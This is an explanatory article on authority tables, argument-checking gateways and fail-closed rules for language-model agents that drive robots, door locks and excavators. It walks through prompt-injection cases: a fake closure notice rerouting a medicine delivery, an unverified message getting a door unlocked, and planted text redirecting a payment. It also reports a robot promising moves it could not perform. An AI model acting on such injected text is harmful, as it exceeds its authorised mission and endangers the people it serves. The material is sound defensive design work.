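# Authority tables and tool allowlists for language-model agents that act on physical systems

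## Planners, skills and permissions: the background

An authority table sets out what a language model may do with a machine. For each routine that moves hardware, it lists who may call the routine, with which arguments, under which conditions and with whose approval. A program outside the model enforces these rules. Such tables have become necessary because language models can now turn a plain-language order into a series of steps for a delivery robot, a door lock or an excavator, and a wrong step can open a door or drop a load.

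The *planner* is the language model that chooses the next step; it proposes actions but does not drive motors itself. A *skill* is a named routine with arguments that produces a physical effect, such as navigate(place) or unlock(door). A *tool* is anything the planner can call, including skills and read-only functions such as reading a sensor. The simplest restriction is a *tool allowlist*, which lists the tools a given agent may call; the system blocks calls to any others. Such a list can allow or block navigate as a whole, but it cannot allow navigate for one room and block it for the room next door. Most of the trouble with physical agents involves distinctions of this kind.

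### From an order to a moving part

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to check the permissions of robots that language models control. In its example, an operator asks a hospital delivery robot to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Several pieces of software handle that request before the robot moves, and each can fail in its own way.

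An order can itself be vague. For example, "Bring the package to the office" doesn't specify which package or which office. In the AuthGuard-R design, a program turns the request into a structured mission, which the operator confirms and signs instead of the original sentence. The signature proves who approved the mission, but not that the program picked out the right package.

The planner's context holds the mission along with text from the camera, transcribed speech, retrieved documents and messages from other agents. A language model may follow an instruction that appears in any of these other sources, which security researchers call prompt injection. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its own restrictions, are a known risk for robots as well.

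A translator then converts the planner's output into a skill call. It needs to produce a common form because some models output structured data, others Python and others free text. A poorly written translator can turn a vague plan into a broader action than anyone asked for, or replace an object it cannot identify with the nearest one it can.

The *gateway* is the program between planner and actuators that admits or refuses each request. It may admit too much because the table it uses is too permissive, or because it relies on a permission that has since been withdrawn. It also cannot stop commands that reach the motors by another path. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an architecture in which the hardware accepts commands only from the governing layer. The agent proposes actions, a packaged skill defines what can run, and the governing layer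 determines what is permitted to run at that moment.

The controller is the last component in the chain and converts an admitted call into motor commands. It can carry out a valid command in an unsafe state. If its position estimate is wrong about which room the robot is in, the robot goes to the wrong place even though it has the right permission.

Heavier machines need more steps between the planner and the hardware. For an excavator, *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a generator after the planner. The planner names a skill, a destination, a target and a speed, and the generator calculates the angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket over time. Another program checks that motion against the limits of the joints and cylinders. The gateway then decides whether to release it to the executor, which drives the hydraulics. The extra step also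 matters for permission, because an order to dump a load at a given site does not specify the exact motion. Without a check on the exact motion, an attacker could replace the approved one with another that is also valid but ends somewhere else.

### Can, safe and permitted

A hospital robot is on its way to Station 101 when its camera picks up a printed notice that the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as an update and produces a new route. A conventional safety monitor may approve every step of that route because it involves no collision or excess speed, even though the operator authorized delivery to Station 101.

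Whether the machine can do something, whether doing it is physically safe and whether anyone has permitted it are separate matters, and Chepuri and Srivastava write the hospital case as a formula that keeps them apart. For a plan P, let X(P) be 1 if the robot can carry out the plan from its starting state, S(P) be 1 if the safety model accepts every step, and A(P) be 1 if the mission authorises every step; otherwise each is 0. The plan hijacks the mission while remaining safe when

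X(P) × S(P) × (1 − A(P)) = 1.

A(P) is zero if any step is unauthorised. S(P) is only the output of a safety model, which may be wrong about the world.

The notice may be an attack, genuine, or a week out of date. Whichever it is, the robot's permissions stay the same, because the camera has no authority over the destination. The robot may stop, ask the operator, or accept a separately signed update. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103. The same route is then permitted, even though the corridor, the robot and the medicine have not changed.

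This suggests that the two kinds of check can be distinguished by what could change their results. A signature can make Station 103 permitted, but it cannot clear a blocked corridor. The *safety check* determines whether an action is physically acceptable. It has to remain separate because an operator can properly authorise a delivery down a corridor where someone has since left a trolley.

The boundary is less clear in practice than the formula implies. Speed, for instance, may fall under both checks. A mission can set a speed limit well below the general safety threshold, and a robot travelling between the two limits is moving safely but without permission. Recording video is also hard to classify, since the same camera action is physically harmless whether it captures a public corridor or a private office. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, a proposed benchmark for robot governance, Qin, Luan and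 colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between what a system can do and what it may do. Their examples include opening a restricted door and entering a prohibited zone, which they describe as "functionally effective yet operationally impermissible".

A *violation* is a call that the authority table does not permit. The planner's request to drive to Station 103 is an attempted violation, and it becomes an executed violation if the robot starts driving. The opposite error, a *false denial*, is the refusal of a request that the table permits. Refusing the request to drive to Station 103 is not a false denial, even if the nurses there wanted the medicine, because the table does not permit the trip.

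### Older ideas from computer security

Designers of shared computers faced the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when one machine ran many people's programs and not every program was entitled to the same things. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for such systems. Designs for physical agents rely heavily on several of them.

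*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is meant to limit the damage from an accident or an error. The hospital robot needs its obstacle sensors and access to the public corridor, so its mission permits those but not video recording or entry to private offices. Chepuri and Srivastava extend the idea over time, so that an action allowed before the robot picks up the package may be forbidden after delivery.

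*Complete mediation* requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, this means the system must reliably identify the source of each request. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so a service port that drives the motors directly violates it. They also distrust shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

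The allowlist comes from the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits this principle to E. Glaser in 1965 and justifies it by the effects of design mistakes. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to make the system refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. To *fail closed* is to apply the principle to each decision, refusing whenever a rule, value or reading is missing or invalid.

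*Early Capability Architectures* traces the term *capability* to a 1966 design for a hypothetical operating system by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT. Each running process had a list of capabilities, each of which named an object and stated what the process could do with it, such as read it or write to it. A process could start a subordinate with an empty list and then give it capabilities, but only from its own list. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", which the holder need only present to gain access. The alternative, an access control list, stays with the object and names the *principals* (people, programs or agents whose identity the system can check) that may use it.

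An authority table resembles an access control list for skills. Many of the new designs also use a ticket called a *lease*, a permission limited in scope and time that its issuer can withdraw. Robotics papers also use "capability" to mean something a machine is able to do, whether or not it has permission to do it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure from this period that closely fits language-model agents. Its "nearly true story" takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler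 overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works well. The compiler cannot refuse every file in the system directory, since some users may have legitimate access to one. A list of sensitive names would need revising each time someone adds a file. The code was correct when its authors wrote it and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler a new permission. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy is to have the user pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass.

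An agent that controls a front door can be misused in the same way as the compiler. In an example from *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), another agent tells it to unlock the door because someone has confirmed that the resident is present. The sender has no right to open the door, but the receiving agent does, and if it acts on the message without checking, it lends that right to the sender. Zhan and colleagues call the result "Borrowed Authority". The fault lies in the agent's decision to call the unlocking script, which itself works as its programmer intended.

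The hospital notice has the same structure, with a sheet of paper in place of the other agent. Language models make the old problem worse in one respect, because a planner receives the rule, the request and the supposed evidence as text in a single context, whereas Hardy's compiler at least received the file name as a separate input. This is why Zhan and colleagues move the decision from the model to a program that never reads the message's free text. As Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge, capabilities and signatures cannot prevent misuse of a permission that was too broad to begin with.

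### What changes when the effect is physical

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about stored information. Their principles are harder to apply to physical machines, first because some physical acts cannot be undone. Qin and colleagues point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that blocking a message between programs leaves "no physical residue", while a dropped object or a collision does. Relocking a door, for example, does not remove anyone who has already come in. A record of violations is still useful, but it cannot replace a check before an irreversible act.

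Conditions can also change between approval and action. Heydari Shahna and colleagues distinguish between when the system approves an excavator's motion, when it dispatches the motion, and when the machine carries it out. The joints may drift before dispatch, or the operator may close the dumping site after dispatch, when the full bucket is already on its way. Computer security calls the underlying fault a time-of-check to time-of-use race, though a physical system is more likely than a file to change on its own between the check and the use.

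Withdrawing permission while it is in use is hard even for files. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an owner may not be willing to let a reader finish with a sensitive document, but that cutting the reader off at once may cause severe disruption. Stopping a machine is itself an action, so a loaded excavator in mid-swing needs a checked stopping motion.

This makes fail-safe defaults somewhat harder to justify. Saltzer and Schroeder called a mistaken refusal "a safe situation" because the worst result was a frustrated user who would report it. That reasoning holds for a robot that has not yet left the pharmacy, but it is much weaker for one that freezes in a doorway or an arm that halts while holding something heavy. A designer therefore has to decide what the machine should do after a refusal at each stage of a skill, since "deny" alone does not specify this.

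### Names for the table

"Authority table" is a descriptive name, not a standard term. The literature is young, and each group has coined its own terms. Zhan and colleagues call the rules an "invocation policy" and the place where a program enforces them an "authority boundary". *SkillGuard* (2026), a framework for agent skills in general, has a "Skill Manifest", in which constraints such as allowed file paths narrow each permission.

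| Name | Where it appears | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mission contract | Heydari Shahna and colleagues | Destination regions, allowed skills and numeric limits, with a version number |
| Mission token | Chepuri and Srivastava | A signed mission: robot, actions, objects, regions, limits, conditions and expiry |
| Invocation policy | Zhan and colleagues | For each action, conditions that must all hold and conditions that forbid it |
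| Skill Manifest | *SkillGuard* | Permissions and the constraints that narrow them |
| Policy knowledge base | Qin and colleagues | Admission rules, constraints, profiles of each environment and recovery strategies |

An operator issues a mission contract or mission token for a particular piece of work, while an invocation policy belongs to whoever owns the lock or the motor and stays in force across requests. The hospital robot would plausibly need both: a standing rule that it never enters private offices, and a mission for today that ends at Station 101.

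## Deciding which skills the model may call, and writing the authority table

To write an authority table, the designer first lists every routine that the machine's software can start, including those the planner is not meant to use, and notes the physical effect of each. The designer then sorts the routines by whether their effects can be undone, removes those the job does not need, and writes one row for each remaining pair of principal and skill. If a principal calls a skill and the table has no row for that pair, the call is refused.

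### Listing what the machine can do

A skill's name is a poor guide to its physical effects. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, put OpenAI's o3 model in charge of Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm. Its *perceive* action sounds like reading a sensor, but the camera is at the end of the arm, so the robot has to move the arm to look at a table. If the robot is holding a box with something inside, this movement turns the box over and the contents fall out. *Perceive* therefore belongs among the skills that move hardware.

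*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in the interface. Its control software, KnowBody, lets a model request a new picture from the cameras' current positions. A request for a picture from a different viewpoint counts as a movement and goes through the same checks as any other.

The designer sorts skills into read-only, reversible and irreversible, but a skill's group can change with the circumstances. An empty hospital robot that drives to the wrong ward loses a few minutes, but the same mistake may harm a patient if the robot is carrying medicine that somebody needs at once. Handing a package to a stranger is irreversible because the robot cannot take it back. If a skill could fall into two groups, it is sensible to choose the stricter one.

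Read-only tools need limits too. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that use software tools such as email and payments. It lets a read through without review only if the read is local, a reviewer has already approved that kind of read, and every argument comes from the user. A web address that the agent found on a page does not meet the last condition. For a robot, the obvious counterpart to a read-only software tool is a camera, which changes nothing in the room but may be recording in a private office.

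Skills often come from an outside supplier, with a description attached. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robot whose skills are installable packages, each with a declaration of the resources and access it needs. A separate policy on the robot determines what the package may do, so two hospitals can run the same package under different limits. The declaration helps in compiling the inventory, but it cannot serve as the permission, because the developer of a navigation package does not know which corridors are public.

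A tool description may also be written to mislead the agent. ToolFence therefore gives the agent and the authorisation program separate lists. The agent reads a catalogue that may contain third-party text. The authorisation program reads only a reviewed list, which gives each tool an effect label (such as "read", "financial" or "delete") and marks the arguments that affect permission. A false description can still mislead the agent into proposing a call, but it doesn't change which calls are permitted.

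Removing the tools a task does not need is the easiest step. Lima and colleagues divide the work among four language models, and only the planner can call the tool that moves the robot. The chatbot can speak and can look up the date, the known locations and the latest state of the scene. The model that sorts incoming requests and the model that judges whether the planner has finished have no tools.

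An allowlist can remove too much, and one that leaves out a necessary step mostly stops legitimate work. ToolFence normally lets an agent request a missing permission partway through a task, and a separate language model reviews the request. When Li and colleagues switched this off in one test, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent managed with no defence. The attack success rate hardly changed, going from 5.1% to 4.8%.

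### How large a skill should be

The designer also has to choose how much of a job each skill covers. *ADM-Planner* (Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan, 2026) describes a robot that picks up containers and takes them to recycling stations. Its planner chooses from named skills such as navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify, and lower-level controllers work out the path and the grip. Before anything runs, a fixed program checks the skill's name, the type of each argument, whether the object is in the robot's records, whether the robot has room to carry it, and whether that kind of object belongs at that station.

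A planner limited in this way cannot swing the arm into a wall by choosing bad angles. It can still choose the wrong container, or send the robot to where a container used to be. In a simulation with 14 containers, some of which moved, a robot working from its initial map finished 62% of its missions, compared with 100% when it kept its records up to date. (A fixed selection rule stood in for the language model in those runs, so they measure the cost of stale information and tell us little about the model's judgement.)

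In a live test, Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini seven smaller skills, including extend_arm, retract_arm and navigate_to_bin, and it completed all six missions. But when retracting the arm is a separate skill, a planner can omit it and drive off with the arm out. Lima and colleagues handled this hazard with a rule in the prompt, "retract the arm before driving". Putting the retraction inside the navigation skill seems better, because no sequence of calls can leave it out.

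The planner in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* has only one tool that changes the world, *act*, which takes the name of an action and a list of text arguments. The name can be any of eight, including navigate, pick and place. An allowlist of tools could only permit all eight actions or none of them, so the interface is less restricted than its single tool suggests. The gateway has to read the action name, which is the first argument to *act*, before it can apply any useful rule.

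All the errors that Lima and colleagues report came from actions on the permitted list. The robot, Mobipick, sometimes put an object on a table without checking for free space. In a longer task, it relied on an outdated view of the table when putting down a box. Told to pick up "any tool I can use to screw with", it chose a small screwdriver and planned a movement that would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. The prompt already contained rules about checking surfaces, and in another experiment the robot followed them, inspecting the target table before it fetched the box. These were proof-of-concept runs without success rates, so we don't know how often the robot broke the rules. Because it sometimes did, there is good reason to enforce them outside the prompt.

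KnowBody gives the model more freedom. GPT-6 chooses positions for the gripper and when to open or close it, and a separate executor calculates the joint movements and rejects those that exceed joint limits, leave the workspace or make the arm hit itself. The robot completed 12 of 16 trials at placing a toy duck, pushing an apple, writing a digit and pouring water, against 4 of 16 for the same model in a standard coding-agent setup. Two policies trained on robot data never succeeded at writing or pouring in 20 attempts at each. With four trials per task, KnowBody's success rate is a rough figure, but the extra freedom does let the robot attempt jobs for which nobody has written a skill.

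The drawback is that the table has much less information for deciding what to allow. Pushing an apple onto a sheet of paper and pushing a glass off the edge are the same kind of request to KnowBody. A row could limit the region, speed and force, but not the purpose. Direct joint commands, which none of these planners send, would make this problem worse. A row could cap each joint's angle and speed, but the model could still drop the medicine, hit a bystander or throw the package within those caps.

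Steps that must always happen together should be in one skill, as with the arm and the driving. A skill should be split if its steps need approval from different people. "Deliver the package" is too large for the hospital robot because it covers a drive that the dispatcher can approve and a handover that only a nurse should approve.

### Why a list of names is too coarse

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. An attacker has planted text in something the agent reads, which leads it to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead. Both payments use the same tool, send_money, so an allowlist that contains send_money permits both.

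ToolFence replaces the bare name with a record that Li and colleagues call a capability:

γ = (tool, operation, effect, reusable or not, evidence, number of uses, rules for the arguments)

Most of the protection comes from the rules for arguments, and each argument gets one of three. An *attested* argument must equal a value in the user's own request or in a trusted record. A *derived* argument must appear in the output of a particular earlier tool call, such as reading the bill that the user named. A *free* argument can take any value the agent chooses. For the BillPay payment, both the recipient and the amount are attested, and the record allows one use. A program with no language model in it compares the proposed call with the record and rejects it because the recipient is "Mallory" instead of "BillPay".

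Very few arguments of a physical skill can safely be free. For the hospital robot, the destination should be an attested argument, taken from the signed mission. Speed and force need ranges instead, since nobody orders a delivery at exactly 0.7 metres per second. Whoever is responsible for the building or the machine should set those ranges, not the person who wants the package. Gripping force needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because the robot could drop a bottle by holding it too loosely or break it by squeezing too hard.

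Li and colleagues tested only software tools. With Llama 3.3 70B on a benchmark that mixes planted text with poisoned memory, removing the argument rules raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of tasks completed rose by less than a percentage point.

A second experiment added the restrictions one at a time. Li and colleagues collected 551 snapshots of proposed actions and labelled 285 of them unauthorised. Permission by tool name alone let through about 89% of the unauthorised proposals. Adding a check on where the argument values came from reduced this to 81%, adding a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and counting uses as well reduced it to under 2%. None of these steps blocked a legitimate proposal. The size of each drop is weak evidence about real attacks, though, because the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the set themselves.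 The experiment does show that each check catches things the others miss. For example, a robot that may release a package only once, and only after arriving, needs both the stage check and the use count.

Five unauthorised proposals passed every check. In all five, the user's own request contained the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's. No rule about the source of a value can catch this, because the user did supply the number. Similarly, a dispatcher tricked into ordering a delivery to Station 103 will sign a valid mission.

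### What each component may not decide

The first column of an authority table names people, but programs also produce outputs that others may mistake for permission. KnowBody has six components, and Lou and colleagues list for each one what it produces and what it "does not authorize". In plainer words, their table reads:

| Component | What it produces | What it does not authorise |
|---|---|---|
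| Program that assembles the model's input | One input of limited size, with its sources | Any action, or any change to stored knowledge |
| Planner | One choice, and proposed updates to the scene | Running the hardware, or writing stored knowledge |
| Program that answers questions about the robot's body | A measurement, or "unknown" or "invalid" | Execution, or a claim that a motion is safe |
| Executor with fixed limits | The motion planned and achieved, or a rejection | A claim that the task succeeded, or new reusable knowledge |
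| Verifier | A verdict of pass, needs work or blocked | Motion, new success criteria, or new stored knowledge |
| Revision program | Updated knowledge for later runs | Changes to the run in progress |

The third row guards against mistaking reachability for approval. This is easy to do, because a planner's query about whether the arm can reach a point can return "supported". KnowBody therefore adds two fields to the reply, stating that nothing has moved and that safety has not been checked. The executor repeats its own checks before any motion. Lou and colleagues measured whether the robot finished its tasks, so it is unknown whether these boundaries would hold against a planner that tried to bypass them.

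A column of this kind would suit most authority tables. It adds one cell per component, and to fill it in, the designer has to decide in advance that, for example, a successful route calculation is not a reason to open a door.

### Act, ask or refuse

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds a third outcome to the yes or no that requests have received so far, which is to ask the person who gave the order a question. It describes two settings in full, a production cell with a robot arm and one floor of a research building with a delivery robot. Each description lists the robot's skills (16 for the arm and 15 for the delivery robot, including ask and refuse), 18 named locations, ten safety rules, and the kinds of people present with the authority each kind holds. Each ends with a statement that the list is complete and that the model should not assume anything further.

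Derner sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe, and sets a cost for each wrong response. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking about a clear one costs 1. His gate, CATWAY, gets a language model to classify the instruction ten times and to rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A statistical model converts these answers into four probabilities, and the gate takes the action with the lowest expected cost. With Derner's costs, it executes only if

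p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe).

If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, executing it has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Refusing has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and asking has one of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, so the robot asks. An operator who worries more about accidents can raise the penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction without refitting anything.

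Derner fitted the CATWAY gate on 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods: asking the model directly, telling it the costs, and reading the decision from a plan it wrote. CATWAY's cost was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons and in 9 of 18 in the two written settings. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, even after a scripted user insisted, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."

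That last result shows little advantage for the gate, since the simpler methods also rarely executed an unsafe instruction (between one and four times in 852 first decisions). The gate improved on them largely by avoiding other mistakes, which it did by asking more questions. It carried out 72% of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. It also needs eleven model answers per decision, and Derner settled on the candidate designs and the selection rule after seeing test results. Every decision was about text, with no robot involved.

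The larger problem for an authority table is that CATWAY's "unsafe" class includes instructions from people who are not entitled to give them. It puts a visitor's request for an ordinary delivery in the same class as a manager's order to send the robot down a stairwell, although approval can make only the delivery acceptable. Only six of the unsafe instructions came from a visitor, an unknown person or a printed sign, and Derner does not report results for them separately.

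The robot also has to ask the right person. CATWAY sends the question to whoever gave the instruction, which works when the instruction is ambiguous but not when that person lacks permission, because a visitor can't authorize a request by confirming it. The table therefore needs to record both that the robot should ask and who can give approval. If a badge reader can identify the speaker, the system should not rely on the model's estimate of who is speaking.

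### Hiding a tool or refusing it

A designer can block a skill by hiding it from the planner or by showing it and refusing any call to it. Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling a house, takes the first approach and lets the householder choose which devices the assistant can see. Hiding devices shortens the model's input and makes it less likely to try using them. But this control is as coarse as a list of tool names, because it applies to a whole device rather than to particular actions on it.

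Hiding tools can stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks if the designer misjudges which tools they need. Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with ToolFilter, a defence that restricts which tools the agent can use. On a set of office and banking tasks with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFilter cut successful attacks from 21.2% to 1.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 48.3%. With ToolFence, the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks and no attacks succeeded. ToolFilter was also noticeably weaker against attacks that used a permitted tool but changed an argument. Because ToolFence also checks arguments, these results don't isolate the difference between hiding a tool and refusing a call to it, and nobody appears to have tested that difference on a robot.

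When ToolFence refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the agent as feedback, and the agent can then go back to the original task. A refusal also leaves a record of the attempted violation, while hiding a tool leaves few such records because the planner will seldom try a tool it cannot see. But a planner that can see a forbidden skill may keep requesting it or promise it to someone. Hiding the skill does not fully prevent such promises. The outdoor robot in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, tested in simulation, correctly declined to do a somersault but then offered driving patterns that it could not perform.

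It is reasonable to hide skills that this agent will never need, such as the maintenance controls, and to show skills whose permission depends on the mission or the arguments, with the gateway refusing any call that isn't permitted. The gateway must still refuse calls to hidden skills, because a model can output a call to a tool that is not on its list, perhaps because the tool's name appeared in a document it read.

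### A table for the hospital robot

The following table applies all this to the delivery from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101. It assumes a robot with a locked compartment and no arm. The planner submits every call except *stop* and manual driving, so the first column names the person whose authority the call uses. The numbers are placeholders, and two entries are deliberately wrong.

*Author's illustration, not taken from any hospital or paper*

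| Authority of | Call and type | Allowed arguments | Conditions | Approval | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | read_sensor(name), read-only | Position, obstacles, battery; no stored images | None | Standing permission | Report the fault |
| Dispatcher | navigate(place, speed), reversible | Desk A or Station 101, by public corridors; up to 0.8 m/s | Compartment locked; before 14:30 | Signed mission | Stop clear of doorways and ask the dispatcher |
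| Dispatcher | open_door(door), irreversible if someone enters | The two fire doors on the route | Robot at the door | Signed mission | Wait clear of the door |
| Pharmacist | open_compartment(package), reversible | The package in the mission, once | Robot stationary at Desk A | Pharmacist's badge | Stay locked |
| Nurse | release(package, recipient), irreversible | The package in the mission, once | Robot stationary at Station 101 | The nurse whom the planner names as recipient | Stay locked and ask the dispatcher |
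| Pharmacist or nurse | close_lid(force), reversible | Up to 30 newtons | Nothing across the opening | Standing permission | Leave the lid open and do not drive |
| Anyone | stop(), reversible | None | None | None | The gateway never refuses this call |
| Technician | drive_manually(direction, speed), reversible | Workshop only; up to 0.2 m/s | Compartment empty | Technician's key | Motors off |

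Five kinds of people (the fifth is everyone else) and eight calls make forty possible pairs, most of which have no row in the table. Recording video is not listed, so the gateway refuses it by default, as it would any skill added by a later software update. Everyone may call *stop* because a slow robot on a flat floor can halt almost anywhere. The table for an excavator with a loaded bucket would have to restrict who may call it.

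The first error is in the nurse's row. The approval column accepts any nurse the planner names, so the planner supplies its own approval. If the planner's context includes an unverified message that Nurse Lee is waiting at the desk, the planner can write "Nurse Lee" into the call, and the compartment opens for whoever is standing there. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with medicine in place of the billing file. In ToolFence's terms, the nurse's identity is a free argument that should have been attested. The corrected entry is "badge of a nurse on duty at Station 101, from the reader on the robot", and the gateway gets the identity from the reader without involving the planner.

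The second error makes the table too strict. The 14:30 deadline in the navigation row applies to every trip, including the trip back. If a crowded lift delays the robot until 14:31, it is no longer allowed to go to Station 101 or return to Desk A. It stands in a corridor with medicine on board until the dispatcher signs a new mission. No entry looks wrong by itself, so a reviewer who reads the table row by row will probably miss the problem. Adding a separate row that lets the robot return an undelivered package to Desk A with no deadline fixes it. A reviewer can find gaps like this by supposing, at each stage of the job, that the next call fails, and checking that the table still allows the robot to take itself and its load to a safe place.

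## Turning the table into rules a program can check

The entry "Robot stationary at Station 101" in the hospital table is clear enough to a nurse. Before a program can check it, somebody has to decide which stored value holds the robot's position, what that value must equal, and what happens if it is missing. Two of the 2026 designs handle this differently. Edge Skillguard, from Zhan and colleagues (not the SkillGuard framework), gives each action a short list of conditions. In AuthGuard-R, from Chepuri and Srivastava, an operator signs a description of one job, and the system compares every action with it.

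### Seven conditions for a front door

A request in Edge Skillguard has three parts: the sender's identity, the action and a free-text message. The program that carries messages between agents vouches for the identity, and the gateway ignores the message. It looks up the policy for the action and tests it against a store of current leases and sensor readings. A policy contains *guards*, which must all hold, and *deny conditions*, none of which may match. The gateway admits the request only if

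(g₁ and g₂ and … and gₖ) and not (d₁ or d₂ or … or dₘ)

where each g is a guard and each d a deny condition. Every condition compares a field with a fixed value or with a second field, using one of seven operators.

| Operator | The condition holds when |
|---|---|
| eq | the field equals the given value |
| neq | the field is present and differs from the given value |
| in | the field is one of the listed values |
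| not_in | the field is present and is none of the listed values |
| includes | the field is a list that contains the given value |
| fresher_than | the field is a time less than the given number of seconds ago, and not in the future |
| eq_field | two fields hold the same value |

The policy for unlock(front_door) has six guards, G1 to G6, and one deny condition, D1. Suppose manager_agent asks the agent in charge of the locks to unlock the door and says that somebody has confirmed the resident is at home. manager_agent holds a valid lease, but the last reading that placed the resident at home is 187 seconds old.

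| | Condition | Stored value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | lease.issuer eq root_agent | root_agent | Holds |
| G2 | lease.grantee eq_field envelope.sender_id | manager_agent in both | Holds |
| G3 | lease.scope includes unlock(front_door) | A list with that one action | Holds |
| G4 | lease.base_commit eq_field current_commit | c41 in both | Holds |
| G5 | presence_source in phone, cam, button | phone | Holds |
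| G6 | presence_observed_at fresher_than 30 | 187 seconds ago | Fails |
| D1 | deny_mode in vacation, lockdown | none | No match |

The first four guards check the lease. The root agent must have issued it (G1) to the agent now making the request (G2) for this door (G3). The stored state of the home must still have the version number that the lease refers to (G4), so the lease lapses when the version changes. G5 accepts a phone, a camera or the door button as the source of evidence that the resident is there. G6 sets the *freshness window*, which limits how old a reading can be. It requires 0 ≤ age < 30, so this reading, with an age of 187, is too old. D1 would block the request if the house were in vacation or lockdown mode, but it is in neither.

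The gateway refuses a request if any guard fails. It also records every condition that failed, here a reading that was 187.0 seconds old when the limit was 30. The resident may be at home, but the gateway does not accept the manager's assurance in place of a reading. The same request passes once a newer reading arrives.

### A missing field and a capital letter

Now suppose the reading is 5 seconds old, but the field presence_source is missing. G5 fails and the door stays locked, because in Edge Skillguard a missing field fails every guard, including those that use neq and not_in. This needs an explicit rule because many programming languages treat a missing value as different from any given value, which would satisfy neq. For example, Zhan and colleagues' policy for a night lock contains the guard "night neq true", which would pass without the rule if the night field were missing.

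Next, suppose that the field is present but holds "Phone" instead of "phone". G5 fails again because the comparison is exact. The evaluator does not ignore capitals, trim spaces or convert the text "41" into the number 41. A program that accepted near matches would need a rule for which ones count, since "guest_phone" is also close to "phone". Most people would accept "Phone", as did some of the language models that Zhan and colleagues tested as gatekeepers. The drawback of exact matching is that if a software update starts writing "Phone", the door will not open on that evidence until somebody corrects it.

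For a deny condition, exact matching has the opposite effect. If the store holds "Lockdown" with a capital L, D1 finds no match and the door can open during a lockdown. The same happens if deny_mode is missing. Zhan and colleagues aim for any missing field to lead to refusal, but their detailed rules treat a deny condition on a missing field as not matching. Their existing language can fix this by replacing D1 with the guard "deny_mode eq none". With that guard, a missing mode, a misspelt mode, or any mode added later leads to refusal. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to a single field, because the guard names the mode that permits unlocking instead of the modes that forbid it.

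Edge Skillguard also checks the policy when loading it and rejects any policy with an unknown operator, a missing value or an empty list of guards. An empty list would admit everyone, because "all guards hold" is trivially true when there are none.

### A signed mission

The main fields of an AuthGuard-R mission appear below for the hospital delivery, with a few values added for illustration.

| Field | Value for the delivery |
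|---|---|
| Robot identity | This robot only |
| Actions | Navigate, carry, hand over, use the obstacle sensors |
| Objects | The one medicine package |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, the public corridor, Nurse Station 101 |
| Limits | Speed up to 0.8 m/s |
| Conditions on the state | Hand over only at Station 101 |
| Time window | Until 14:30 |
| Approval level | The operator for the corridor; a supervisor as well for any restricted area |

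The record also holds a mission number, the issuer, a version and a *nonce*, a value that no other mission uses. A program encodes the record as bytes and computes a short fingerprint of them, which the operator signs. The encoding must always produce the same bytes for the same mission and different bytes for different missions.

The number of approvals an action needs depends on its risk score in the current state. It needs one approval below a first threshold, two between the first and second thresholds, and a larger number, set in advance, above the second. Each site chooses its own scores and thresholds. The planner cannot lower the score by describing an action more mildly, because the gateway scores the action's standard form, not the planner's wording.

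Chepuri and Srivastava define permission formally. Let Π_M(s, t) be the set of actions that mission M permits when the robot and its surroundings are in state s at time t. An action a is *authorised* when

a ∈ Π_M(s, t).

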